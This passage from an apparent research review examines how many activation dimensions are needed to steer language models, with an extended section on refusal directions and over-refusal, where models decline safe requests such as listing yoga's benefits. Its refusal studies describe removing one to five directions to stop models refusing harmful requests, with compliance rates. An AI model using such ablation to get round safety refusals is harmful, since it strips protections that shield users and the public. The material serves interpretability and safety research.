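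They also shortened the search by trying only the 15 layers where the contrast vectors agreed most, measured by the average cosine between them at the last token of the prompt. The number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility found in a run fell from 13.7 to 8.2, which they report as a 39.8% reduction. The best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average, but the shortcut noticeably reduced utility in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case.

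The results for Gemma-3-27B are good evidence that one direction is often enough. The best utilities ranged from 74 to 93. For 10 of the 20 concepts, steering scored higher than the average of the five instructions that asked for the concept, and for the other 10 it scored at most 5.8 points lower. Steering beat the best of the five instructions for only three concepts. The search chose the layer and strength using the same questions as the final scores, which favours steering a little.

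The evidence is weaker for the other two models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best utility was 59.9 for evil and 66.1 for the Golden Gate Bridge. These scores are only 9.9 and 16.1 points above the 50 that a perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept would get.

### When the best direction depends on the question

Robertson and colleagues also measured how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another. They call this granularity:

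G = γ / A

Here γ is the average cosine between contrast vectors from the same question, and A is the average over all pairs. They calculate G at each layer and average the results.

Suppose all five instruction pairs give the same direction for each question, but that direction is (1, 0) for half of the questions and (0, 1) for the other half. Then γ is 1 and A is about 0.5, so G is about 2. The average vector points halfway between the two directions and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. For any question, half of the average vector's squared length is along the direction for the other half of the questions.

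The measured values were much lower, between 0.73 and 1.30. A value below 1 means that the vectors differ more between instruction pairs than between questions, because two vectors from the same question always come from different pairs.

Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best utility across all 60 combinations of model and concept. The pattern also holds within each model, where the rank correlation across concepts was about −0.38 in Gemma-3-27B, −0.45 in Llama-3.3-70B and −0.51 in Gemma-2-2B. Granularity still leaves most of the variation in utility unexplained. In Gemma-3-27B, the two lowest utilities were for apathetic and self-deprecating answers, neither of which has high granularity. Instructions also scored poorly on these two, mainly because the judge rated the answers as incoherent, so the low scores do not show that one direction was too few.

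Robertson and colleagues then divided the variation among the contrast vectors by source. The question accounted for 42%, the instruction pair for 16%, and the combination of the two for the remaining 42%. They conclude that the variation due to the question limits every one-vector method, since "a single vector cannot represent a subspace".

An analysis of this kind normally measures variation around the average vector, so the 42% does not mean that the average misses 42% of each contrast vector. With five instruction pairs and 100 questions, differences between questions account for 99 of the 499 degrees of freedom, so about 20% of the variation would fall between questions by chance alone. The measured share is about twice that, which suggests that the direction depends on the question.

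Robertson and colleagues found the main direction along which the questions differed and steered with it alone, for eight concepts in Gemma-3-27B. Utility fell by 18.8 points on average, which is unsurprising because the direction was nearly perpendicular to the concept's average vector. The experiment does not show that adding a second direction would help. A better test would keep the average vector and add a positive or negative amount of the second direction, depending on the question. The researchers leave such methods to future work.

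*Curveball Steering* (2026) computes a separate change for each activation. For corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction, these changes formed several clusters instead of pointing in one direction. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, starts from a vector for each input, computed from contrasting prompts. Those prompts aren't available in normal use, so it trains a predictor to estimate the vector from the input. Both methods apply one vector at a time, but together the vectors can span many dimensions.

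### Concepts with many values

The strongest reason to use several directions is that some concepts have many values. One vector might make a model talk about animals but always produce the same few. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested this on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, using activations from just before a word such as "Egypt" in sentences that lead up to that word.

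They compared single directions with affine subspaces, which are ordinary subspaces shifted away from zero. A point in an affine subspace has the form

s = b + Lz,

where b is the offset, the k columns of L are perpendicular directions of length one, and z contains k random coefficients. Appapogu and colleagues set b to the average activation for the concept. They found L in several ways, one of which takes the top k directions from the differences between class means. To steer, they sampled a point s and replaced h with (1 − α)h + αs, which moves the activation part of the way towards s. A new sample can lead to a different animal.

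Each test used 30 samples on each of five prompts. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned the concept, were fluent and followed the instruction. A fourth score, for diversity, measured how evenly the answers were spread over individual animals and over categories such as birds and fish. Answers that mentioned only four mammals, each equally often, would score 0.28 out of 1 for individual animals and 0 for categories. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any of them is low.

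| Overall score | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, difference of means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Affine subspace, differences between class means | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Samples in all directions around b | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Affine subspaces did better than one direction in all four models, but the rank seems to have mattered little. Appapogu and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and describe the affine methods' scores as "generally stable" across them, with slight improvements for some concepts. Removing the offset lowered the scores in every model, and they attribute much of the advantage to the offset. The subspace's directions also matter, since in three of the models, sampling in all directions around the offset b did much worse than sampling within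 the subspace.

The offset b also makes it harder to count dimensions. A rank-one affine subspace is a line that usually does not pass through the origin, so its points span a plane. Someone who counts b as a direction would call the subspace two-dimensional.

The single directions had no offset, which put them at a serious disadvantage. The random coefficients average zero, so if the benchmark samples single directions as the paper describes, about half of the samples point away from the concept. This could explain much of the difference in concept scores, which ranged from 0.27 points in Llama to 1.01 in Gemma-3-1B.

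The differences in diversity were smaller, between 0.07 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 2. When Appapogu and colleagues steered in the usual way, by adding a single direction to h, the answers often covered only a few examples of the concept. They therefore used the interpolation formula for single directions as well, so the scores in the table understate how much coverage the usual method loses. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* likewise presents diversity as the main benefit of sampling.

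Measures of coverage should include held-out values, meaning those not used to find the subspace. In Gemma-3-1B, sampling from the affine subspace produced 72 mentions of held-out animals and 36 of held-out countries, compared with 41 and 11 for one direction. The subspace had no such advantage in Llama, where it produced 25 and 12 mentions, compared with 29 and 14 for one direction.

The score can also be high for words that don't form a coherent concept. As a control, Appapogu and colleagues applied the same methods to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "bird", "king" and "rain", which should not share a small subspace. In Gemma-3-27B, this list scored higher than some real concepts.

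For days of the week, which models arrange in a circle, the researchers also fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days and sampled points along it. In Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93, compared with 1.33 for one direction and 1.84 for the best affine subspace. In Llama, the curve scored 1.71 and the best affine subspace 1.81. Sampling along the curve varies only one number, the position on the curve, but the activations span more than one dimension.

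### Using a subspace to find one vector

A multi-dimensional subspace can also improve steering when the final intervention adds only one vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses a subspace to remove unrelated features from a difference of means. If most of a concept's examples happen to be about sport, for instance, the difference may also point towards sport.

The method starts with δ, the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. For each concept, it computes a scatter matrix S, which measures how far the activations spread from the overall average in each direction. It then subtracts r times the other concepts' average S from the target's S, keeps the k leading eigenvectors of the result, and projects δ onto them.

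Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second an unrelated topic. Let δ be (3, 2), and let the target have a variance of 1 in each coordinate, so its scatter matrix has 10 and 5 on the diagonal and 6 elsewhere. The other concepts have a scatter of 1 in the first coordinate and 13 in the second. δ is 34 degrees from the concept's axis. With k = 1, the steering vector is 18 degrees from that axis when r = 1 and 3 degrees from it when r = 10. With k = 2, the projection keeps all of δ. A larger k therefore filters less in this method. The intervention is one-dimensional at every k.

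To test the filtering, the researchers selected training examples so that about 90% came from one topic. Without the projection, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 46%. With the projection, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

The main experiment tested the method on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using four benchmarks that cover truthfulness, personality, emotion and a wide range of short concept descriptions. The last, AxBench, includes concepts such as "words related to fishing" and combines ratings of the concept, fluency and relevance into a score from 0 to 2. The method beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On AxBench, it scored 48% to 70% higher than the next-best steering method and 75% to 151% higher than the plain difference of means.

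| AxBench score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r = 1 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive covariance, k = 32 and r tuned | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Contrastive covariance, both tuned | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Prompting | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Tuning r raised the scores by 0.12 to 0.14, but tuning k as well added only 0.02 to 0.03. The selected ranks, which ranged from 4 to 32 on TruthfulQA and from 1 to 32 on AxBench, are therefore weak evidence about the dimension of a concept. On AxBench, tuning selected k = 1 for 17 of the 50 concepts in Llama, 3 in Qwen3-8B and 16 in Gemma, so the method found and steered with a single direction for these concepts.

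### Average success, coverage and consistency

These studies' findings about dimension conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure success differently. Robertson and colleagues average their ratings over 100 questions, so one vector can score well even if it fails on some of them. Appapogu and colleagues test whether repeated samples produce many different animals or countries. A fixed vector is poorly suited to producing that variety, though it may be adequate for making a model talk about animals.

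Consistency across inputs is a third standard, and high granularity suggests that one vector may not meet it. But poor consistency can also come from a contaminated vector. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, steering with the plain difference of means produced fluent replies about the concept 36% of the time at the start and 10% at the end. The rate fell from 93% to 80% with the contrastive covariance vector, and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. A better vector therefore made steering much more consistent without adding dimensions. Similarly, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a difference of means into several basis vectors, and steering with one of these changed the model's answers more consistently across prompts than steering with the original mixture.

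The comparisons also differ in how much tuning each side received.

| Comparison | What both sides shared | What only one side had |
|---|---|---|
| One direction and affine subspaces | The same layer and a search over strength | An offset and a choice of ranks for the subspaces |
| Difference of means and contrastive covariance | The same layer and the same range of strengths | Tuned values of k and r, and data from other concepts |
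| Added vectors and conceptors | A search over strength at each layer | One additional setting for conceptors |

In the first comparison, the researchers reported results for the affine methods at the best rank for each concept, while a single direction has only one possible rank. They also fixed one layer for each model. If Robertson and colleagues are right that the best layer varies between concepts, this could hide good single directions, but also good subspaces.

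The second comparison is fairer when k and r are fixed at 32 and 1 for every concept, because then only the strength is tuned. With those settings, contrastive covariance steering still beat all the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. But neither it nor the other methods steered with several dimensions, so this is evidence for a better way of estimating one vector.

The third comparison does involve a multi-dimensional intervention. A conceptor multiplies the activation by a matrix, so it changes each input differently. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors had win ratios of 0.70 to 0.82 in most layers of Gemma-2-2B, while added vectors stayed near 0.50 to 0.62. The two methods performed about equally where one direction accounted for most of the concept's variance. We would expect this pattern if the extra dimensions were useful. However, the researchers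 chose the best settings for each layer on a test set of only 50 examples, and conceptors had more settings to choose from.

None of these studies tuned single-vector and multi-dimensional interventions with the same search over layers, strengths and other settings. The fairest test of rank is within the affine methods, where the layer, offset and tuning procedure stay the same and only k changes. Increasing k from 1 to 16 made little difference in that test.

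## Refusal as a test case

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Researchers have measured the dimension of refusal more often than that of most other behaviours, and their estimates range from one to more than five. Only the earliest of the main studies included models with more than 20 billion parameters.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a single direction, which was a difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be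 dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed scores on most general benchmarks, though TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. But comparing the means of two groups of prompts gives only one direction at any given place in the network, so the experiment could test a single direction and could not have found two. It shows that one direction was enough to change the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that refusal is one-dimensional.

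Arditi and colleagues call their result more of an "existence proof" and say that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Harmfulness and refusal do seem to differ. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for them at different token positions, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had stopped it from refusing.

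The effect of removing the direction also depended on the prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests in one benchmark without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models did not show this gap. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the system prompt did not fully explain the difference, but one direction did not control refusal equally well in every context.

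### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effects instead of averaging activations. They then looked for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone starts from N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

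Every direction in the cone should induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest sampled directions became less effective as the cone's dimension grew, and this happened at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen models.

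*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models: Concept Cones and Representational Independence* concludes that refusal occupies a multi-dimensional cone and not a single direction. However, a cone can exist even when the model's decision depends on only one number. Suppose a model represents harmless requests as (0, 0) and harmful ones as (1, 1), and refuses whenever the sum of the coordinates exceeds 1.5. Adding enough of any direction with nonnegative coordinates to a harmless request causes refusal, and projecting any such direction out of a harmful request prevents it. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the decision depends only on the sum.

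| Direction removed | (1, 1) becomes | Sum | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | No |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.04 | No |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |

Adding 1.6 units of any of the first three directions to (0, 0) also produces a refusal. The same is true of every direction between the two axes, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone even though its decision depends only on the sum of the two coordinates.

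In a five-dimensional version of the example, a harmful request has a coordinate of 1 in each dimension, and the model refuses when the coordinates sum to more than 4.5. Removing any direction with no negative coordinates lowers the sum from 5 to 4 or less, so the model stops refusing. These directions form a five-dimensional cone. The cone therefore shows that removing any one of many directions is enough to stop refusal, but not that the model needs five directions to refuse or that a researcher needs to remove five.

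The example also reproduces the weakening at higher dimensions. Removing one basis direction takes away half of the sum in two dimensions but only a fifth in five, so with a little noise the basis directions would fail first. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise report that the basis vectors, which form the edges of the cone, tend to degrade first. Real models may work differently from the example, but the existence of a cone is not enough to tell whether they do.

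### Orthogonal directions that are not independent

Two perpendicular directions may still affect each other through later layers. Suppose a network writes a harm signal along direction a at one layer, and the next layer copies it to a perpendicular direction b. Removing a at the earlier layer also removes the signal from b. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect with a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. Removing either direction made later activations less aligned with the other.

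They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer under study,

- the cosine between the activation and λ is the same with and without the ablation of μ, and
- the cosine between the activation and μ is the same with and without the ablation of λ.

The search found several directions that approximately met this condition with the difference of means and with one another. Each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, but those found later had a weaker effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several directions together suppressed refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers gave no such improvement.

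This is better evidence for multiple dimensions than the cones are, because the researchers removed several directions at once. Whether it shows several refusal mechanisms depends on what counts as a mechanism. In the five-coordinate example, removing one coordinate leaves the others unchanged, and removing two lowers the sum more than removing one, yet all five separate signals contribute to a single decision. The search also optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

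### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when they lack information, cannot do what the user asks, or will not pretend to have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Directions estimated from different samples of prompts in the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories.

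Adding these directions had very similar effects. The test used equal numbers of prompts that the models originally refused and answered, so refusal rates started at 50%. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the rate to at least 92% on prompts it should refuse and at least 93% on benign ones. But differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusals sooner than the directions for unclear or impossible requests. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception in Qwen, where it left the two rates at 50% and 47%, respectively.

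The directions differed more in the reasons the models gave for refusing. In Gemma, the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities produced refusals that cited its capabilities in all 25 responses checked. Most safety directions produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. One dimension may therefore be enough to control whether a model refuses, but controlling the reason it gives takes several.

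Removing a direction produced different results from adding one. The table shows how many prompts, drawn from all the categories, the models originally refused but no longer did after the removal.

| Model | Direction from one category | Mixed direction, headline result | Mixed direction, average of five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14% | 81% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39% | 70% | 38% |
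| Qwen-7B | 1–74% | 87% | 35% |

The headline figures match those of the most successful prompt selections in the paper's appendix. Random samples drawn evenly from the categories did much worse on average, but usually still better than a direction from one category.

A shared component could explain most of this. Suppose the direction for category i is g + sᵢ, where g is common to all refusals and the sᵢ are perpendicular to g and to one another. If g and every sᵢ have length one, any two category directions have a cosine of 0.5, and adding either to an activation increases its component along g by the same amount. Removing the direction g + s₁ from an activation g + s₂ removes only half of g. Removing the average of the category directions instead removes all of g and leaves s₂ minus the average of the sᵢ. A model could therefore have one shared signal for refusing and separate components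 for the reason.

In another test, Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction from Gemma. Refusals fell from 100% to 0–15% in the safety-related categories, but only to 34–45% for requests that were incomplete or unanswerable, exceeded the model's abilities, or treated it as human. Joad and colleagues infer that these refusals have components the safety direction does not capture. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a direction from one of the safety datasets changed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals in the test summarised in the table. The effect seems to depend heavily on which safety prompts supply the direction.

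Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features. For each of the 11 categories, they listed the 1,000 dictionary directions most associated with refusal. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 directions appeared in all 11 lists. This supports a shared core, but lists this long may include many directions barely related to refusal, which would inflate the overlap.

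### Mistaken refusals

A model over-refuses when it declines a safe request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a violent sentence. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these mistakes with refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusals needed more principal components to account for 80% of the variance, and the difference persisted through the middle layers.

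They also estimated directions separately for each task and measured how much of each set its best single direction captured.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful-request refusal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% | 32.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% | 6.2 points |

The order is the same in all three models, but the gap is large only in Llama. The component count also includes variation unrelated to refusal. In these models, activations cluster by task, and over-refusals lie within the clusters for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Over-refusals spread over several tasks would therefore need extra components even if they all had the same cause.

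Removing the harmful-request direction lowered over-refusal in Llama from 55% to 25%, and refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A method that also used the task eliminated over-refusal and left refusal of harmful requests at 30%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single global direction is unsuitable for correcting over-refusal. That seems right if the aim is to correct over-refusal without weakening proper refusals, but removing the global direction did cut over-refusal by more than half.

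### Ranks one, three and five in Qwen models

In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) varied the number of directions in five models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the edited model answered with harmful information. The last three columns use directions from Winninger's own method.

| Model | No edit | Difference of means | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 5 |
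|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Winninger concludes that one direction is not enough in models with at least 8 billion parameters. Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so removing the extra directions was not just damaging the models. But in the smallest model, removing random directions raised the success rate from 22% to 45%.

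Size is probably not the whole explanation, because one direction worked well in Qwen2.5-7B but poorly in Qwen3-8B, which is only slightly larger. The Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that refusal in such models depends on both the activations and the written reasoning. Editing the activations could therefore fail because the written reasoning still leads the model towards refusal.

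The method of choosing directions mattered as much as the rank. At rank three in Qwen3-8B, two other methods reached 22% and 28%, while Winninger's reached 62%. The number of directions needed to pass 50% therefore depends on both the method and the model, and a better single direction might also have passed it.

The extra directions also mostly failed to induce refusal. When Winninger added each direction separately to activations in Qwen3-8B, the first made the model refuse harmless requests. The second sometimes did too, but the model soon produced nonsense. The third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none.

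### Monotonicity and saturation

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* requires a subspace to work in both directions. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably induce and suppress a behaviour. To measure it, the researchers assign two values to each response: M is 1 if the model refuses, and Q is 1 if the response is coherent. Otherwise, each is 0. The two steerability scores are

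S_add = average of M × Q,

S_abl = average of (1 − M) × Q.

The first measures coherent refusals after adding a vector, and the second measures coherent responses that don't refuse after an ablation. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if both scores meet two conditions:

- Monotonicity: S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for every k below t.
- Saturation: S(k) ≈ S(t) for every k from t upwards.

These conditions are not enough. If both scores were 5% at every rank, the conditions would hold with t = 1, even though no subspace controlled the behaviour. The word "reliably" excludes this case, but the definition sets no minimum score.

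The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, with k equal to 1, 2, 3 or 5. The researchers built subspaces from 200 contrast vectors in three ways: cluster centres, PCA and singular value decomposition. They studied safety refusal, which comes from training and occurs with harmful requests, and instructed refusal, which occurs when the prompt tells the model to decline, even if the question is harmless, such as one about nuclear fusion.

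To test addition, they used 50 harmless questions. To test ablation, they used 50 questions in each of four settings: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless questions with the instruction to refuse everything. They sampled three responses to each question.

Safety refusal could be steered with a single direction in both models. Adding one direction almost saturated the score, and removing one was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, whether or not the model was instructed to refuse them. All three methods gave effective subspaces in Qwen, but PCA did not in Llama, probably because PCA first subtracts the mean, which here removes the difference of means.

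Instructed refusal was much harder to control. Subspaces for safety refusal did little to suppress it, and subspaces estimated from instructed refusals did not control it reliably even at rank five. In Llama, steerability with cluster centres largely levelled off after rank three, but ablation remained ineffective in all four settings. The researchers conclude that refusal has no single geometry and that its dimension depends on context.

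A failure at rank five does not show that the dimension is above five, since the five directions may have been the wrong ones. The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is also uneven, because the safety directions came from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts, before any answer, while the general directions came from the last token of completed responses, some refusing and some helpful. The general directions may describe what a finished refusal looks like and miss the signal that leads the model to refuse. Contrasting the same harmless question with and without the instruction would make the comparison fairer.

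The instruction also stays in the prompt during the ablation, so the model can extract information from it again at later layers and token positions. A probe refitted after the ablation could show whether the signal had been removed, but the study doesn't report one. The addition results can't show whether refusal needs several directions at once, because adding a fixed combination of directions is the same as adding a single vector.

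### Low scores from incoherent answers

In Qwen, ablation at ranks three and five made responses incoherent, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* marks those results in grey. The ablation score counts incoherent responses as failures, so it can fall even when the model has stopped refusing. An invented example with 100 responses shows how:

| Rank | Coherent refusals | Coherent answers | Incoherent responses | Ablation score |
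|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The score halves although refusals disappear, so someone who saw only the score might think that the model still refused requests after the larger ablation. A score based only on refusals would count degenerate output as a success. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) avoids both problems by reporting refusals, real compliance and degenerate output separately.

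The incoherence also weakens the evidence for saturation. Because the results at ranks three and five are in doubt, the Qwen ablations can show only that two directions did no better than one. For instructed refusal, the loss of coherence leaves the dimension unknown, because the larger subspaces may have contained both the refusal signal and directions the model needs for writing.

### How training can change the dimension

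Refusals often begin with the same few words, and this may be one reason why a single direction works so well. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2-1B, using a measure called stable rank. For a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Stable rank stays close to 1 when one direction dominates. For example, three directions with squared singular values of 10, 1 and 1 have an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of 1.2.

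If each possible first token of a refusal has its own axis, the stable rank of the training targets is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1.25 when 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 4 when refusals are split evenly among four first tokens. Labunets argues that training on repetitive openings pushes activations in similar directions, and finds stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in the original model's refusal activations.

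To test the argument, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. Training on more openings led to a higher stable rank and made removing one direction less effective. The dimension of refusal may therefore differ between models simply because their developers wrote different refusals. Labunets did not try removing several directions at once, so the experiment does not show how many would have to be removed to stop the copies trained on more openings from refusing.

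### What remains in dispute

The cones are compatible with the finding that safety refusal can be steered along one dimension. Both results imply that one suitable direction is enough, and the steering study found several that worked. The weak control of instructed refusal also fits the results for Llama-2's system prompt and for the non-safety categories. The remaining disagreements are about newer models, the role of the extra directions, and mistaken refusals.

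The evidence on newer models conflicts. Arditi and colleagues controlled refusal with one direction in a 72-billion-parameter model, but Winninger could not do so in an 8-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different generations of models and different measures of success, and no study has applied the same tests to both sets of models.

The role of the extra directions is also unclear. They could belong to separate refusal mechanisms, to different reasons for refusing, or to one harm signal spread over many coordinates. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers some support for a single harm signal. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson patched increasingly large parts of a three-dimensional moral subspace between 42 pairs of matched requests. The effect on moral judgements kept growing with the number of dimensions patched, but the effect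 on refusal levelled off at one harm direction.

However, about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace, and the experiment could not determine how many dimensions that part had. The pattern also varied between models. In Llama, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was inconclusive.

Studies disagree most sharply about whether mistaken and proper refusals share a direction. In Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.10 between the directions for refused benign prompts and refused harmful ones. Maskey and colleagues reported 0.90 for a similar comparison in Gemma-3-4B and 0.67 in Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different prompts as well as different models. Maskey and colleagues often placed harmful text inside a harmless task, so their mistaken refusals may contain much of the same harm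 signal as proper refusals.

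## Ways of choosing the rank

Among the refusal studies, Maskey and colleagues counted the components that account for 80% of the variance, while Winninger raised the rank from one to five and measured how often the model complied. Because one method is based on variance and the other on compliance, they can give different ranks for the same activations.

| Rule | Question it answers | When it can mislead |
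|---|---|---|
| Number of classes minus one | How many dimensions can the class means span? | The means need fewer, or shift on new data |
| Share of variance | How many directions reconstruct most of the data? | Noise or unrelated variation is large |
| Effective rank | How widely is the variance spread? | Someone uses it as a cut-off |
| Shuffled data or noise threshold | Which directions stand out from chance? | Irrelevant structure stands out too |
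| Cross-validated score | Which rank works best on a task? | Many ranks work almost equally well |
| Removal until a refitted probe fails | How many directions does this method have to remove? | The method removes the wrong directions first |
| Saturation of an effect | When do extra directions stop mattering? | The effect grows slowly, or shrinks |

### The number of classes

The simplest rule sets k to the C − 1 bound, one less than the number of labelled values. Sorting people's ages into ten bands gives nine dimensions, and labelling 80 individual years gives 79, even if the network represents age along a single line. The rule can also give too few dimensions for new data, as it did when Punglia and colleagues removed ten directions for 11 languages and tested the result on a second set of problems.

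The number of values a concept can take may also predict the best rank for reading the concept better than the best rank for controlling it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied 12 relations between parent concepts and their children in Llama 3.1 8B, using a linear map of adjustable rank. The rank that gave the best accuracy tended to be higher when parents had more children, with a correlation of 0.65. The rank that scored best on a causal measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of children. Twelve relations are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

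### Shares of variance

The explained-variance rule keeps the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ t,

where the σ are the singular values in descending order and t is a threshold such as 90%. Suppose a set of contrast vectors has nine squared singular values, which add up to 100.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared singular value | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
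| Running total | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 100 |

An 80% threshold gives rank 3, a 90% threshold gives rank 5, and a 98% threshold gives rank 8. Nothing in the data favours one threshold over another. Tang and colleagues used a 98% threshold and found about 60 to 70 dimensions in most of their tests. They also warn that the number depends on the threshold and the estimator.

High thresholds are especially sensitive to noise. Suppose the same data also contain 20 directions of noise, each with a squared value of 1. The total rises to 120, and the three thresholds now give ranks 7, 17 and 27. The 98% rule keeps more than three times as many dimensions as before, although the concept has not changed.

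In *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several thresholds on one task. They wanted to improve a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by training it on its own answers. For a few maths problems, they computed gradients, which measure how small changes in the model's attention vectors would affect how likely it is to give the correct answer. They then projected the attention vectors onto the leading directions of these gradients while the model wrote the answers it would be trained on, and removed the projection before training. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each of two maths benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

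| Directions kept | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Top quarter | 19.0% | 33.0% |
| Top half | 23.0% | 32.3% |
| Top three-quarters | 18.0% | 28.3% |
| Enough for 90% of the squared size | 20.3% | 33.3% |
| Enough for 95% of the squared size | 16.7% | 29.3% |
| Bottom half | 17.0% | 25.0% |
| All (training without projection) | 17.0% | 19.3% |

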